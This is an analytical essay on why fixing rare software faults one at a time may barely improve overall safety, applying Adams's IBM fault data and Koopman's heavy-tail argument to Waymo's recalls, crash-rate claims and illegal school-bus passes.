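Even a complete and permanent fix may do little for overall safety if it removes one rare cause out of thousands. Edward Adams of IBM found this pattern in several of the company's large software products when he estimated how often individual faults caused failures (*Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, 1984). On a single machine, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure around once every 5,000 years, on average. Only about 2 per cent would do so at least once every five years.

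In a program with 1,000 such faults, removing the rarest 330 would prevent one failure per machine every 15 years, while removing the 20 most frequent would prevent at least four every year. Since any fix can introduce a new fault, Adams concluded that customers often gained nothing by installing fixes for rare problems they had not yet encountered.

A rare fault shows up much sooner in a large fleet than in a single car. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, a fault that occurs once in 5,000 years of driving would appear about every 20 months.

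Koopman applied a similar idea to self-driving cars in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). A distribution has a heavy tail when very rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the total. In the invented comparison below, two fleets each fail once every million miles, and their operators fix every cause perfectly the first time it appears.

| | Few causes | Many causes |
|---|---|---|
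| Number of causes | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each one appears | Every 10 million miles | Every 10 billion miles |
| Causes fixed after 50 million miles | Almost certainly all 10 | About 50 |
| Failures after that | One every 150 million miles | Still about one every million miles |

The operator with many causes could truthfully announce that it had fixed 50 problems and that none had come back, but its cars would be only about half a per cent safer.

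Waymo's history looks partly like the second column. Waymo has filed at least eight recalls since early 2024, for behaviour as different as driving into floodwater and hitting a utility pole. Its school-bus failures alone seem to have had several causes. But the fleet's mileage has grown so much that rarer faults would have appeared even if the software had been improving quickly. At two million miles a week, a fault that occurs once in 100 million miles appears about once a year.

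### What the crash rate adds

Waymo's published comparisons suggest that its crash rate has fallen, whereas it should have stayed roughly level if fixing problems barely changed the total. In December 2025 the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported Waymo's claim of 88 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. By November 2026 the claim was 95 per cent, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an article from the aggregator Head Topics that deserves some caution. These claims imply that Waymo's serious-injury crash rate fell from 12 per cent of the human rate to 5 per cent, a drop of more than half.

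The two percentages may not be comparable, because Waymo entered new cities and began driving on freeways, and it may have changed the human benchmark. If both are running totals, the recent improvement would have to be even larger than it looks. If Waymo's mileage had tripled between the two figures, for example, the serious-injury rate over the newer miles would have to be only 1.5 per cent of the human rate. That is possible, but so low that a change in the comparison seems at least as likely an explanation for the improvement.

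A real fall in the total would be evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Koopman's argument. It would not refute his point about fixing surprises one at a time, because the fall could come from operators retraining their networks on huge amounts of driving, which can make thousands of rare situations safer at once. It also would not show that any particular class of failure had gone, just as Tesla's crash rates do not.

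Waymo's defenders could reply that only the total matters. A person injured in a crash doesn't care whether the cause was old or new, and engineers who spend a year eliminating one rare behaviour can't spend that year on a common one.

The school-bus figures strengthen this reply. NHTSA told FOX 7 Austin that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, or 3.6 a year. With the survey estimate of 39.3 million illegal passes a year, that is about one death for every 11 million passes. Even if a pass by a Waymo were a hundred times as dangerous as an average one, the 25 or so in Austin would together have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of killing a child. Preventing a few serious crashes at intersections would probably save more lives than preventing those passes.

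But an overall rate also lets an operator offset harm to one group with benefits to another. Fewer injuries among passengers don't make up for a greater risk to children getting off a school bus, who didn't choose to ride in the car. A dangerous behaviour also doesn't show up in the observed crash rate until it causes a crash. And some failures are easy to prevent. Good performance at intersections is a poor reason to leave a car able to drive past a school bus's extended stop arm.

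Engineers can reasonably aim to eliminate a few behaviours that they can define clearly and block with a rule, such as moving off with a person under the car. For most other classes of failure, it is more honest to state an upper limit on the failure rate, because no amount of driving can show that the rate is zero. For example, Waymo could tell a school district that its cars had made no illegal passes in 60,000 encounters on the current release, and that its monitoring had detected 18 of the last 20 passes recorded by bus cameras. Allowing for the passes that monitoring misses, the district could work out that the rate was probably below about 1 in 18,000 and decide whether that was good enough.
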